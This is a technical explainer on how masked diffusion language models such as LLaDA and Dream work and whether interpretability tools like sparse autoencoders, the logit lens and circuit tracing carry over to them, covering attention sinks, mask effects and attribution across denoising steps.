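# Do Sparse Autoencoders, the Logit Lens and Circuit Tracing Work on Language Models That Do Not Write Left to Right?

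## How non-autoregressive language models work

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most models in use today are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, predict each piece of text from the pieces before it, and never revise what they have written. Several other designs do not follow that order. A diffusion language model starts from a completely corrupted sequence, usually a row of blanks, and restores it over many passes. A masked encoder fills a few gaps in an otherwise complete text, and an any-order model can predict the parts of a text in any order the user chooses.

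Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing are standard tools for studying the internals of language models, and researchers developed them on autoregressive models. All three operate on vectors inside the network. Non-autoregressive models compute such vectors too, but they use context on both sides of a position, take inputs that contain blanks, and process the same positions repeatedly.

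### The transformer

Nearly all of these models, autoregressive or not, use a transformer network. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. For each token, the network looks up a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers, typically a few dozen, then updates the vector at every position.

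Each layer has two parts. Attention gives every position a weighted mix of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match, and it is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it, so the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a running sum:

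$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attention}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{\ell}$$

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can measure how much each layer added to it, and can also inspect the partial sum after any earlier layer.

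Language models differ in which positions attention can use. Autoregressive models use causal attention, so each position receives information only from itself and the positions to its left. In "The bank of the river", the vector at "bank" cannot contain information from the word "river". Adding words on the right doesn't change the vectors on the left, so the model can compute each position once and cache the intermediate results. The model is also trained to predict the token at position $i+1$ from the vector at position $i$, for every position in the sequence.

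Bidirectional attention removes the causal restriction, so every position can draw on every other. The vector for "bank" can include information from a later "river", and changing one token can alter the vectors at every position. LLaDA, the model introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses bidirectional attention in a transformer otherwise much like Meta's autoregressive LLaMA 3. One drawback is that LLaDA cannot use the ordinary cache, because stored results stop being valid when the surrounding text changes.

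### Training by hiding tokens

Diffusion models first succeeded with images, where a network learns to remove random noise from pixels. Text has no obvious equivalent, because a token cannot be slightly noisy. The most common solution, used in masked diffusion models, is to replace tokens with a special mask symbol that serves as the noise (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*). The more corrupted a text is, the more masks it contains, until nothing else is left.

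A training step begins with a real text $x_0$ of $L$ tokens. The procedure draws a mask rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with the mask symbol M with probability $t$, independently of the others. The result is $x_t$. The network runs once on $x_t$ and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position, and the training loss compares those distributions with the tokens that were there. In the form that Nie and colleagues give for LLaDA, the loss is

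$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{masked}}\big(-\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over texts, mask rates and random maskings, and $x_0^i$ for the original token at position $i$. The sum runs over the masked positions only. At each one, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. The cross-entropy is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

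The factor $1/t$ corrects for the varying number of masked tokens, which is $tL$ on average (*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, 2025). In a ten-token text, the loss covers about two tokens at a mask rate of 0.2, each with weight 5, and about eight at a rate of 0.8, each with weight 1.25. The total weight is about ten in both cases, so each masked token counts for more when most of the text around it is visible.

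With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive training minimises directly. This bound distinguishes masked diffusion from older masked encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT also learns to restore masked tokens through bidirectional attention, but its training masks a fixed share of them, about 15 percent. BERT is good at representing existing text, but it is not trained on the nearly blank inputs from which generation starts. Masked diffusion models are, because their mask rate varies randomly across the whole range.

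LLaDA receives no separate input for $t$. Nie and colleagues rely here on a proof that the ideal prediction for a masked token depends only on the visible tokens, whatever stage the process has reached. (The network could still work out the mask rate from the proportion of masks in its input.)

### Generation as a loop

To generate text, the model runs the corruption backwards. The user fixes the length of the answer and the number of denoising steps, and the answer starts as a row of masks behind the prompt, which stays visible throughout. Each denoising step takes the mask rate from its current value $t$ down to a lower value $s$:

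1. The network runs on the whole sequence and predicts a token for every masked position at once.
2. The sampler writes all these predictions in, which gives a complete draft of the answer.
3. It keeps some of the new tokens and turns the rest back into masks, so that the mask rate falls to $s$.

On average, a fraction $s/t$ of the tokens that were masked before the step are masked again after it, because of how training masks tokens. Each token has probability $t$ of being masked at the current rate and probability $s$ at the lower rate after the step, and every token masked at the lower rate is also masked at the higher one. A token that is masked now should therefore still be masked after the step with probability $s/t$.

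The sampler usually keeps the predictions with the highest probability and remasks the others, a rule called low-confidence remasking, although in theory it should choose at random which to keep. *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training LLaDA along its own generation paths, reports that this rule works much better than random choice. The paper also points out that the rule makes generation differ from training, because generation reveals tokens in an order that depends on the model's confidence, while training hides them at random. LLaDA can also divide a long answer into blocks and complete the blocks from left to right.

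In this example of the loop, the prompt is "What kept you awake?" and the answer has six tokens. The sampler takes three steps and keeps the two most probable predictions in each of the first two steps. The probabilities are invented, and □ stands for a mask.

| Step | Answer at the start of the step | Predictions at masked positions | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | The 0.90, dog 0.41, were 0.38, barking 0.55, all 0.62, night 0.81 | The, night |
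| 2 | The □ □ □ □ night | dog 0.44, were 0.43, barking 0.71, all 0.88 | barking, all |
| 3 | The □ □ barking all night | dogs 0.52, were 0.56 | dogs, were |

The mask rate falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, then to 0. The first draft is "The dog were barking all night", which is ungrammatical because the network predicts each position separately. "Dog" is slightly more likely than "dogs" in one position, "were" is slightly more likely than "was" in the next, and nothing in that pass makes the two agree. They agree in step 3, but the sampler again fills both at once, so they could have mismatched. A fourth step would have removed this risk, because the sampler could have kept only "were" and predicted the noun after the verb was fixed. The main tradeoff in such models is between speed and quality. Fewer steps are faster, but the sampler must fill more tokens in each one, which gives tokens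 chosen together more chances to clash.

The network also recomputes every position at each step. The token "The" is fixed after step 1, but its residual stream keeps changing as the network fills in the text to its right. An autoregressive model with causal attention would compute that position only once.

In plain masked diffusion, a token cannot change once it has been decoded. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) calls this a fundamental limitation, and He and colleagues illustrate it with an answer to "What is 1+1?" in which a wrong word, chosen at the first step and never changed, spoils the result. Some newer samplers can mask tokens again after earlier steps have kept them. Kuleshov and colleagues use "remasking" only for this operation, whereas in the LLaDA papers it means discarding predictions the model has just made.

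By contrast, the predictions for tokens that are still masked can change from draft to draft, sometimes for the worse. In a study by He and colleagues, LLaDA's final answer was right on 18.2 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. In a further 9.8 percent of cases, at least one of the 256 intermediate drafts had the right answer but the final text did not. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the figures were 38.7 and 6.2 percent. Unlike an autoregressive model, which extends a single text, a diffusion model thus produces a series of complete and sometimes conflicting answers during one generation.

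### The link to any-order prediction

An any-order autoregressive model also produces tokens one after another, but in an arbitrary order. Training draws a random ordering $\pi$ of the positions and asks the network to predict each token from those that come earlier in the ordering, with mask symbols in place of the tokens still missing:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(x_0^{\pi(i)}\mid x_0^{\pi(<i)}\big)\right]$$

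Nie and colleagues note that this loss is equivalent to the masked diffusion loss. The reasoning is short. Suppose $l$ tokens are still missing. The ordering is random, so the next one to predict is equally likely to be any of the $l$, and its expected cost is $1/l$ times the summed cost of all the missing tokens. A full ordering passes through every value of $l$ from $L$ down to 1. Adding up those $L$ terms gives the same result as drawing one value of $l$ at random and multiplying by $L$:

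$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{masked}}\big(-\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x_l$ is the text with exactly $l$ tokens masked. Since $l/L$ is the mask rate, $L/l$ is the familiar $1/t$. Masking exactly $l$ tokens and masking each token with probability $t$ come to the same thing on average, although the exact count gives steadier estimates: Nie and colleagues needed 128 random maskings for a stable value, against more than 1,000 with the other form.

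A masked diffusion model in effect learns to predict text in every order. Its equivalence to an any-order autoregressive model applies only to training. A sampler that decodes one token per step uses the network as an any-order model, but a sampler that decodes several tokens per step treats them as independent given the visible text, which no autoregressive model does. Samplers that choose positions by confidence also use some orders far more often than others, while the training loss weights all orders equally.

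### The models that researchers have studied

Most interpretability work on diffusion language models covers a few open models, and their differences affect how to interpret the results.

| Model | Starting point | Training loss | Position $i$ predicts the token at |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | random weights | cross-entropy, weight $1/t$ | $i$ |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | cross-entropy, weight set per token | $i+1$ |
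| DiffuLLaMA | LLaMA-2-7B | weighted cross-entropy | $i+1$ |
| MDLM | random weights | cross-entropy, weight $1/t$ | $i$ |
| SEDD | random weights | score entropy | $i$ |

LLaDA-8B has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), and Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They found that it performed roughly as well as LLaMA 3 8B overall, better on mathematics and worse on several tests of common sense. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a successor of the same size, reports that the original performed worse than strong autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5. Bidirectional training makes LLaDA's recall depend less on direction. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, it supplied the next line correctly in 48.8 percent of 496 cases and the preceding line in 42.4 percent. GPT-4o, an autoregressive model from OpenAI,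 scored 82.7 percent forwards and 34.3 percent backwards.

In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) reduced the compute needed for training by starting from the finished weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba. They continued training with masks on 580 billion tokens. The vector at position $i$ still predicts the token at $i+1$, as in Qwen, even though attention now runs both ways. The prediction for a masked token therefore has to be read one position to the left of the mask. This shift came from DiffuLLaMA, an earlier conversion of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. Ye, Xie and colleagues also replaced the single loss weight $1/t$ with a separate weight for each masked token, which is larger when visible tokens are close by.

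Dream and DiffuLLaMA may retain much of the internal structure of the autoregressive models they were adapted from, so a tool that works on them might work because of that structure. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so success on it is better evidence that a tool suits diffusion models as such.

MDLM and SEDD are much smaller, around the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, so detailed experiments on them take little compute. MDLM uses the same loss as LLaDA. SEDD, by Lou, Meng and Ermon, instead trains its network to estimate a probability ratio: how many times more or less probable the sequence would become if a given token replaced the one at a given position. Its loss, the score entropy, penalises errors in these ratios.

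Developers have since built larger and faster models. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 100 billion parameters. The company Inception released its commercial Mercury 3 in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model produces 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast, cheap models of OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026, Google announced DiffusionGemma, an open model converted from the autoregressive Gemma 4 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026). It produces about 1,500 tokens per second, but its quality is lower than Gemma 4's, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

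DiffusionGemma also uses random tokens from the vocabulary instead of masks. Its training corrupts text with these tokens, and generation starts from a block of 256 of them, any of which the model can revise until the block is finished. It therefore has no distinction between masked and visible positions, which much of the research on LLaDA and Dream depends on.

### The tools in brief

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens score highest at that point. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Dream and LLaDA, hoping that each direction, or feature, would match a concept people can name. Circuit tracing uses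 transcoders, sparse networks that approximate the MLP layers, to graph how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output for one input.

Researchers also test for causes by changing activations inside the network. In ablation, they remove a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and measure how much the model's performance drops. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another, for example from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Italy is", and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

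## What the standard tools assume and which assumptions fail

An interpretability tool can "transfer" to a diffusion language model in three senses, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can both be run on diffusion language models. A logit lens needs an intermediate vector and the unembedding matrix, an SAE needs a large supply of activation vectors, and diffusion models provide all of these. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained SAEs on the residual streams of MDLM, SEDD, LLaDA and Dream, and used an adapted logit lens to help choose the layers. Some adaptation is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues call the usual SAE recipe "not plug-and-play" for these models, because someone has to decide which positions supply the training data and how to repeat steering over many steps. Running the tools proves little about whether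 they work, since both produce an output for any input. Even a vector of random numbers, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, gives some token the highest score.

A stronger claim is that the tool's output is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes. That takes a test inside the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the residual stream $x$ at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, let the remaining layers run, and measured how the loss on masked tokens changed:

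$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(x \leftarrow \hat{x}) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

A change near zero means the reconstruction kept most of what the later layers use, though the labels on individual features may still be wrong. Circuits require a separate test. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network that is sufficient to produce a behaviour, so the behaviour should remain when researchers disable the rest of the network.

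The third claim is that a trained dictionary or a known finding from an autoregressive model carries over. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) deals with moving trained SAEs between language models, but it uses Pythia, Gemma and GPT-2, which are all autoregressive. Wang and colleagues inserted SAEs trained on the base version of Dream into its instruction-tuned version. These SAEs worked about as well as ones trained on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but failed at the deepest. Both versions are diffusion models, so this result doesn't show whether a dictionary could still work after Qwen is converted to Dream.

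The standard tools depend on six assumptions. All six hold at least roughly in autoregressive models, and each causes some trouble in diffusion models.

### 1. Position stands for time, so the model computes each activation once

In an autoregressive model, position 40 also corresponds to the point in the writing when the text was 40 tokens long. Later tokens don't change the vectors at that position, so a single pass over the finished text reproduces every vector the model computed while writing it. The standard tools rely heavily on this. A logit lens display is usually a grid of layers against positions, an attribution graph places each feature at a layer and a position, and activation patching selects its targets by layer and position.

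Take a model with 32 layers, like LLaDA-8B, and an answer of 128 tokens, leaving the prompt aside. An autoregressive model with a cache computes one vector per layer and position:

$$32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$$

A diffusion model that decodes one token per step needs 128 denoising steps, and it recomputes every position at each of them:

$$32 \times 128 \times 128 = 524{,}288$$

To identify a vector, a researcher now has to give the step as well as the layer and position. Rerunning the model on the finished answer doesn't remove this need, because it yields 4,096 vectors for a text without masks. The model never received that input during generation, since even the last step began with one mask.

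The extra vectors matter partly because they are not all near copies of one another. Wang and colleagues tracked the strongest SAE features in Dream at positions whose tokens were already fixed. In deep layers those features kept changing from step to step, and they changed more when the sampler decoded confident positions first than when it chose positions at random. Neighbouring steps are still similar enough for methods to save time by reusing stored states across them. *Elastic-dLLM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists many such methods. Unlike an autoregressive cache, these methods are approximate, so an analysis of a model running with one of them describes a slightly different computation from the one the model performs without it.

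### 2. Information flows from left to right, so the last position has access to everything

With causal attention, only the last token of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first token of the answer from that position's vector. Researchers therefore often read, patch or steer at that position. Causal attention also simplifies circuit tracing, because no arrow in an attribution graph can run from a later token to an earlier one.

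With bidirectional attention, every position can use information from the whole text, so it is unclear which prompt position is best for steering. An attribution graph must include arrows both forward and backward through the text, which roughly doubles the possible connections between positions. The graph still has no loops within one pass, because every arrow goes from an earlier layer to a later one.

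In practice, the models use nearby text much more than distant text. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 tasks in which a model has to infer a rule from examples, such as picking the adjective out of three words. Each prompt contained a block of ten relevant examples and 40 distractors about numbers, and the answer was a single token. LLaDA and Dream were most accurate when the relevant block was next to the masked answer, regardless of where in the prompt the answer was. Dream also did better when the block was on the left, which resembles the behavior of its autoregressive parent model.

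Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the $1/t$ weight in the training loss is the cause, because it favours texts with few masks, where the neighbouring words usually reveal the answer. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a matching effect during training, in which visible tokens far from a mask barely influence what the model learns from that mask. A tracing tool for these models has to allow for long connections in both directions, but many of the strong connections may be short.

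### 3. The input at every position is a real token

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by collecting the tokens on which it is most active. At masked positions, this list would only repeat the mask token. Attribution graphs have a similar problem because they trace influence back to the input tokens. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) points out that every masked position starts from the same embedding, so attention has to bring in whatever distinguishes one from another. In the 128-step example, 264,192 of the 524,288 vectors, just over half, belong to positions that are still masked.

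Masks could also be useful for attribution, because many attribution methods compare the real input with a baseline that contains no information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask gives diffusion models a natural baseline of this kind, which autoregressive models lack. This works best if masks are neutral. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) explicitly idealises masks as carrying no information except their location, so that predictions depend only on the visible tokens. It also assumes that the number of masks does not affect the output, while acknowledging that in practice it does.

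Piskorz and colleagues measured how far LLaDA departs from this ideal. They mixed the ten relevant examples randomly among the 40 distractors and appended extra masks to the prompt. The model filled all the masks in one step, and the researchers scored only the first, which always stood for the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points in the base version of LLaDA and 27 in the instruction-tuned version. When they appended dots instead, accuracy fell by at most 3 and 10 points, which rules out repetition as the main cause. The loss from masks also grew with the number of distractors, so the masks seem to make it harder for the model to find the relevant examples in a long prompt.

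A 23-point drop in accuracy on a multiple-choice question seems too large to be explained by the extra masks showing that the text continues, though a perfect model might adjust its prediction a little for that reason. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell even further, although it should be familiar with a long visible text followed by a solid row of masks. This is evidence against unfamiliar input as the explanation, even though random masking rarely produces that layout.

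Dream's accuracy fell only 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks, and dots affected it about as much as masks did. Piskorz and colleagues think masks may be less integral to Dream because it started from autoregressive weights. They also appended 50 masks and used gradients to measure how sensitive the answer's score was to each input token. The average sensitivity was 0.234 for a mask and 0.005 for any other token in the base version of LLaDA, and 0.282 and 0.005 in the base version of Dream, although Dream's accuracy was much steadier. Methods that find circuits from gradients could therefore rank masks as highly important in a model whose answers hardly depend on them.

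Most of the lost accuracy returned when the model filled the masks over 40 steps instead of one, especially if it started with the positions it was most confident about. Piskorz and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA with a penalty for changing its predictions when the same prompt had a different number of masks. About 1,200 training steps made it much more robust, whereas fine-tuning without the penalty did not, so the sensitivity comes from training rather than the architecture.

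Masks also carry information. When Wu and colleagues gave the last block of masks the position codes of an earlier block, the text the model wrote there came to resemble the text at the earlier position. The final position also helps the model decide where to stop. Early in generation, the mask most likely to become an end-of-text token tended to be near position 512, the end of the space allotted to the answer. Masks may also help with reasoning. According to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), positions that the model has predicted but not yet decoded can hold intermediate results for other positions to use.

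Experiments should control the number of masks. If two prompts in a patching experiment have different numbers of masks, part of any difference between their results may come from the masks. In one of their tests, Catruna and Radoi added masks far from the target so that every condition had the same total. *CARVE* (2026), a method for generating answers of variable length, directly tests whether extra masks would change the predictions at existing positions before it keeps those masks.

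### 4. Activations come from one stable distribution

An SAE learns its dictionary from a sample of activations, and it is only reliable on activations similar to that sample. For an autoregressive model, the sample comes from ordinary text, and the input during generation is much the same. But a diffusion model's input goes from all masks to none as it generates a single answer. When Wu and colleagues plotted hidden states in two dimensions using t-SNE, which can exaggerate gaps, masked and decoded positions formed two separate clusters. Catruna and Radoi could also read the mask rate, which reflects the stage of generation, from the vector at a single position.

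Attention also changes during generation. The best-studied example is the attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning. Sinks arise because softmax forces the attention weights at each position to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even if nothing in the text is a good match. In autoregressive models it usually goes to the first token, which every later position can attend to.

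Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for sinks in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, a multimodal model trained from LLaDA. They counted a token as a sink if the average attention it received, in one attention head at one step, exceeded that of the other tokens by a fixed threshold, which excluded at least 96 percent of tokens. All three models had sinks. Most of them moved in LLaDA and Dream, while most of MMaDA's stayed in place. LLaDA's sinks typically settled on punctuation, white space or end-of-text tokens for several steps and then vanished. One appeared at step 96 and was gone by step 97. Dream's sinks often began at the rightmost mask and shifted left as the text filled in.

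They then removed the sinks. At each step, they blocked all attention to the strongest sinks from the previous step, chosen separately for every head and layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Test | Sinks removed | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 82 | 76 | 54 | 85 |
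| GSM8K | 1 | 79 | 75 | 53 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 78 | 73 | 54 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 75 | 55 | 37 | 1 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 60 | 37 | 16 | 66 |
| HumanEval | 1 | 64 | 37 | 16 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 61 | 39 | 18 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 57 | 35 | 9 | 0 |

Removing one sink destroyed the autoregressive Llama's performance and barely affected the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues report a drop of less than 1 percent for the diffusion models, but Dream's accuracy on GSM8K fell by three points. Removing ten sinks substantially lowered LLaDA's and MMaDA's accuracy on the maths problems. The comparison with Llama is slightly uneven, because a sink that moved between two steps would have escaped removal in the diffusion models, while Llama's sink stays in place. This probably explains only part of the gap, since many of LLaDA's sinks last for several steps. Rulli and colleagues suggest, but did not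 test, that the sampler protects the diffusion models by leaving positions for later when a missing sink makes the predictions there less confident.

Later work confirms that the sinks move. In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the average position of the sinks over a whole generation. Its variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Methods for shrinking autoregressive models often protect sinks as a rule. With half of LLaDA's weights removed, the average score over eight tests was 53.2 when sinks were discounted and 52.7 with the standard method. This small gain is evidence against applying the rule to diffusion models. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also finds shifting sinks in image generators.

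Researchers agree less on which tokens become sinks. In LLaDA, 37 percent of the sinks that Rulli and colleagues found were masks. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the share of masks at about 2 percent, and most of the rest were punctuation and other structural tokens. Different definitions may explain some of this difference, because Dai and colleagues first averaged over all the heads in a layer, which hides a sink that only a few heads use. *DAWN* (2026) also found that the sinks in LLaDA were mostly punctuation and special tokens.

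Diffusion models seem to benefit from having a sink, even though they can do without any particular one. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined the value vectors, which are what a position passes on when others attend to it. In LLaDA their average length was 2.36 at sinks and 7.60 elsewhere. Heavy attention to a sink therefore adds little to the residual stream, and sinks may serve to take up a head's spare attention. Zhang and colleagues then trained models with a permanent sink, an extra token that every position can attend to but that attends only to itself. In a model with half a billion parameters trained from scratch, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 29.3 to 47.2 percent. Scores on six of the seven other tests also improved.

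Moving sinks mainly make the tools less convenient to use. In an autoregressive model, a researcher can leave the first token out of the analysis. In LLaDA, the positions to leave out depend on the step, layer and head, and averaging an attention map over steps hides how they change. Because the sinks' value vectors are short, a high attention weight also does not necessarily mean a large influence.

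### 5. A position's output is the next token

The assumption that each position predicts the next token matters mainly for the logit lens. In an autoregressive model, the tokens that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the model as "considering" at a middle layer are candidates for the next position. LLaDA predicts the token at the same position, while Dream keeps the shift of the autoregressive model it was built from. A researcher who uses the wrong alignment will assign tokens to the wrong position, and the error is easy to miss because the words still look sensible.

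The logit lens is harder to interpret at visible positions. Autoregressive training gives every position a target, but LLaDA's loss covers only masked positions, so training does not determine what the model should output at visible ones. The lens still produces a ranking of tokens there, but there is no correct answer to compare it with. The same caution applies when researchers label SAE features by the output tokens those features make more likely.

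### 6. One forward pass contains the whole computation

Researchers normally use circuit tracing and patching to explain the output of a single forward pass. Autoregressive models also need many passes to write an answer, but the answer's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, each computed in one pass. Researchers can therefore explain the answer one token at a time.

Even then, researchers can easily answer the wrong question. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows this for OLMoE, an autoregressive model. Over 120 factual questions, the tokens that the model had already written received 29 percent of the attribution for the next token, and the question received 25 percent. These figures correctly describe what the next-token prediction depended on, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know which words in the question led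 to the answer, because the question also influenced the tokens already written.

Suppose a diffusion model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Nguyen separates three questions about this: what explains the half-finished text at some intermediate step, which stage of denoising committed the model to Paris over other capitals, and which words of the prompt led to the final answer. A graph of one forward pass can help answer the first. To find the decisive stage, a researcher has to disturb one step, run generation to the end, and see how the answer's probability changes. Doing this once for each of 128 steps takes 8,256 forward passes, if each run restarts at the disturbed step.

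The sampler is another obstacle because its choices of tokens and positions are discrete, so gradients can't pass through them. A tiny change in confidence can change which position is filled first, and every later choice may then differ. An explanation of how a diffusion model reached its answer has to include the sampler, which is ordinary code outside the network.

### What survives

Within a single denoising step, a diffusion model is still a transformer. It applies its layers in a fixed order, and its residual stream is still a running sum of their outputs. The logit lens, SAEs and attribution graphs all work on this structure. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the final logits are a linear function of such a sum, so a researcher can multiply one layer's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits that layer raised. The function is linear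 only once the sum's scale is fixed, because a normalisation step rescales the sum first.

Catruna and Radoi applied this to small diffusion models. They replaced the varying scale with a constant and briefly fine-tuned the models, which left performance almost unchanged. They could then split the attention score between two positions into exact contributions from earlier components, as researchers do with autoregressive models.

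The network's weights are also the same at every step, so a single dictionary might work throughout generation. In plain masked diffusion without caching, each pass depends only on the current text, so a researcher who saves the text at every step can later recompute any vector. But the sum does not extend from one step to the next, because each pass discards the previous pass's vectors and starts again from the embeddings of the sampler's current text.

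## The logit lens across layers and denoising steps

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network. This gives one readout per layer at each position in an autoregressive model, while a diffusion model also has a readout for each denoising step, so each position has a grid of readouts across layers and steps.

### Two ways to read an intermediate layer

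Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, start from the formula for the model's own output. Let $h_\ell$ be the vector after layer $\ell$, $F_k$ what layer $k$ adds, $L$ the number of layers and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Then

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

where Norm is the final normalisation, which rescales the vector before the last multiplication. The logit lens sets the sum over the remaining layers to zero:

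$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add much the same vector whatever the input, the output relies on that constant contribution, and leaving it out distorts the readout. Different layers may also store the same information along different directions, which the unembedding matrix then misreads. The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that it learns for each layer:

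$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the readout and the model's final distribution, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's output rather than the correct answer, so that training would not reward it for learning anything the model has not.

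A toy example shows the difference. Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary, two-number vectors and no normalisation has to fill the mask in "The capital of France is □". The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "Paris", (−1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "the". After a middle layer, the vector is (1, 2), so the logits are 1, −1 and 2. Suppose the later layers subtract about 2 from the second number on every input. A tuned lens would learn $b = (0, -2)$ and leave the vector otherwise unchanged. In this run, the later layers add (2, −2).

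| Readout | Vector | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, middle layer | (1, 2) | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Tuned lens, middle layer | (1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Model's output | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The middle layer already favoured Paris over Rome, but the logit lens put "the" ahead of both.

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2, where the readouts converged fairly steadily on the final answer, but Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable on other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing sensible before layer 21, whereas the tuned lens gave sensible readouts earlier. The logit lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its token frequencies differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model,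 its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

### What a readout means in a diffusion model

A diffusion model outputs a complete draft at each step, so reading these drafts, such as those that He and colleagues checked in *MDPO*, does not require a logit lens. The drafts come from the last layer and show how the text changes from one pass to the next, while a lens shows how a prediction forms within a single pass.

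The drafts are also a useful baseline for the lens. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, gave LLaDA a question followed by 128 masks and looked at its three most probable tokens for each. The predictions were fairly definite for the first masks but became generic, common tokens for distant ones. So if a lens shows "the" at a middle layer of LLaDA, the cause may be a distortion, as in the toy example, or the model may have no better prediction at that point. The last layer's prediction for the same position and step helps to tell these cases apart.

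At a masked position, the equivalent of BLOOM's problem would be the lens returning the mask symbol itself. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* by suppressing the mask's logit before picking the top token.

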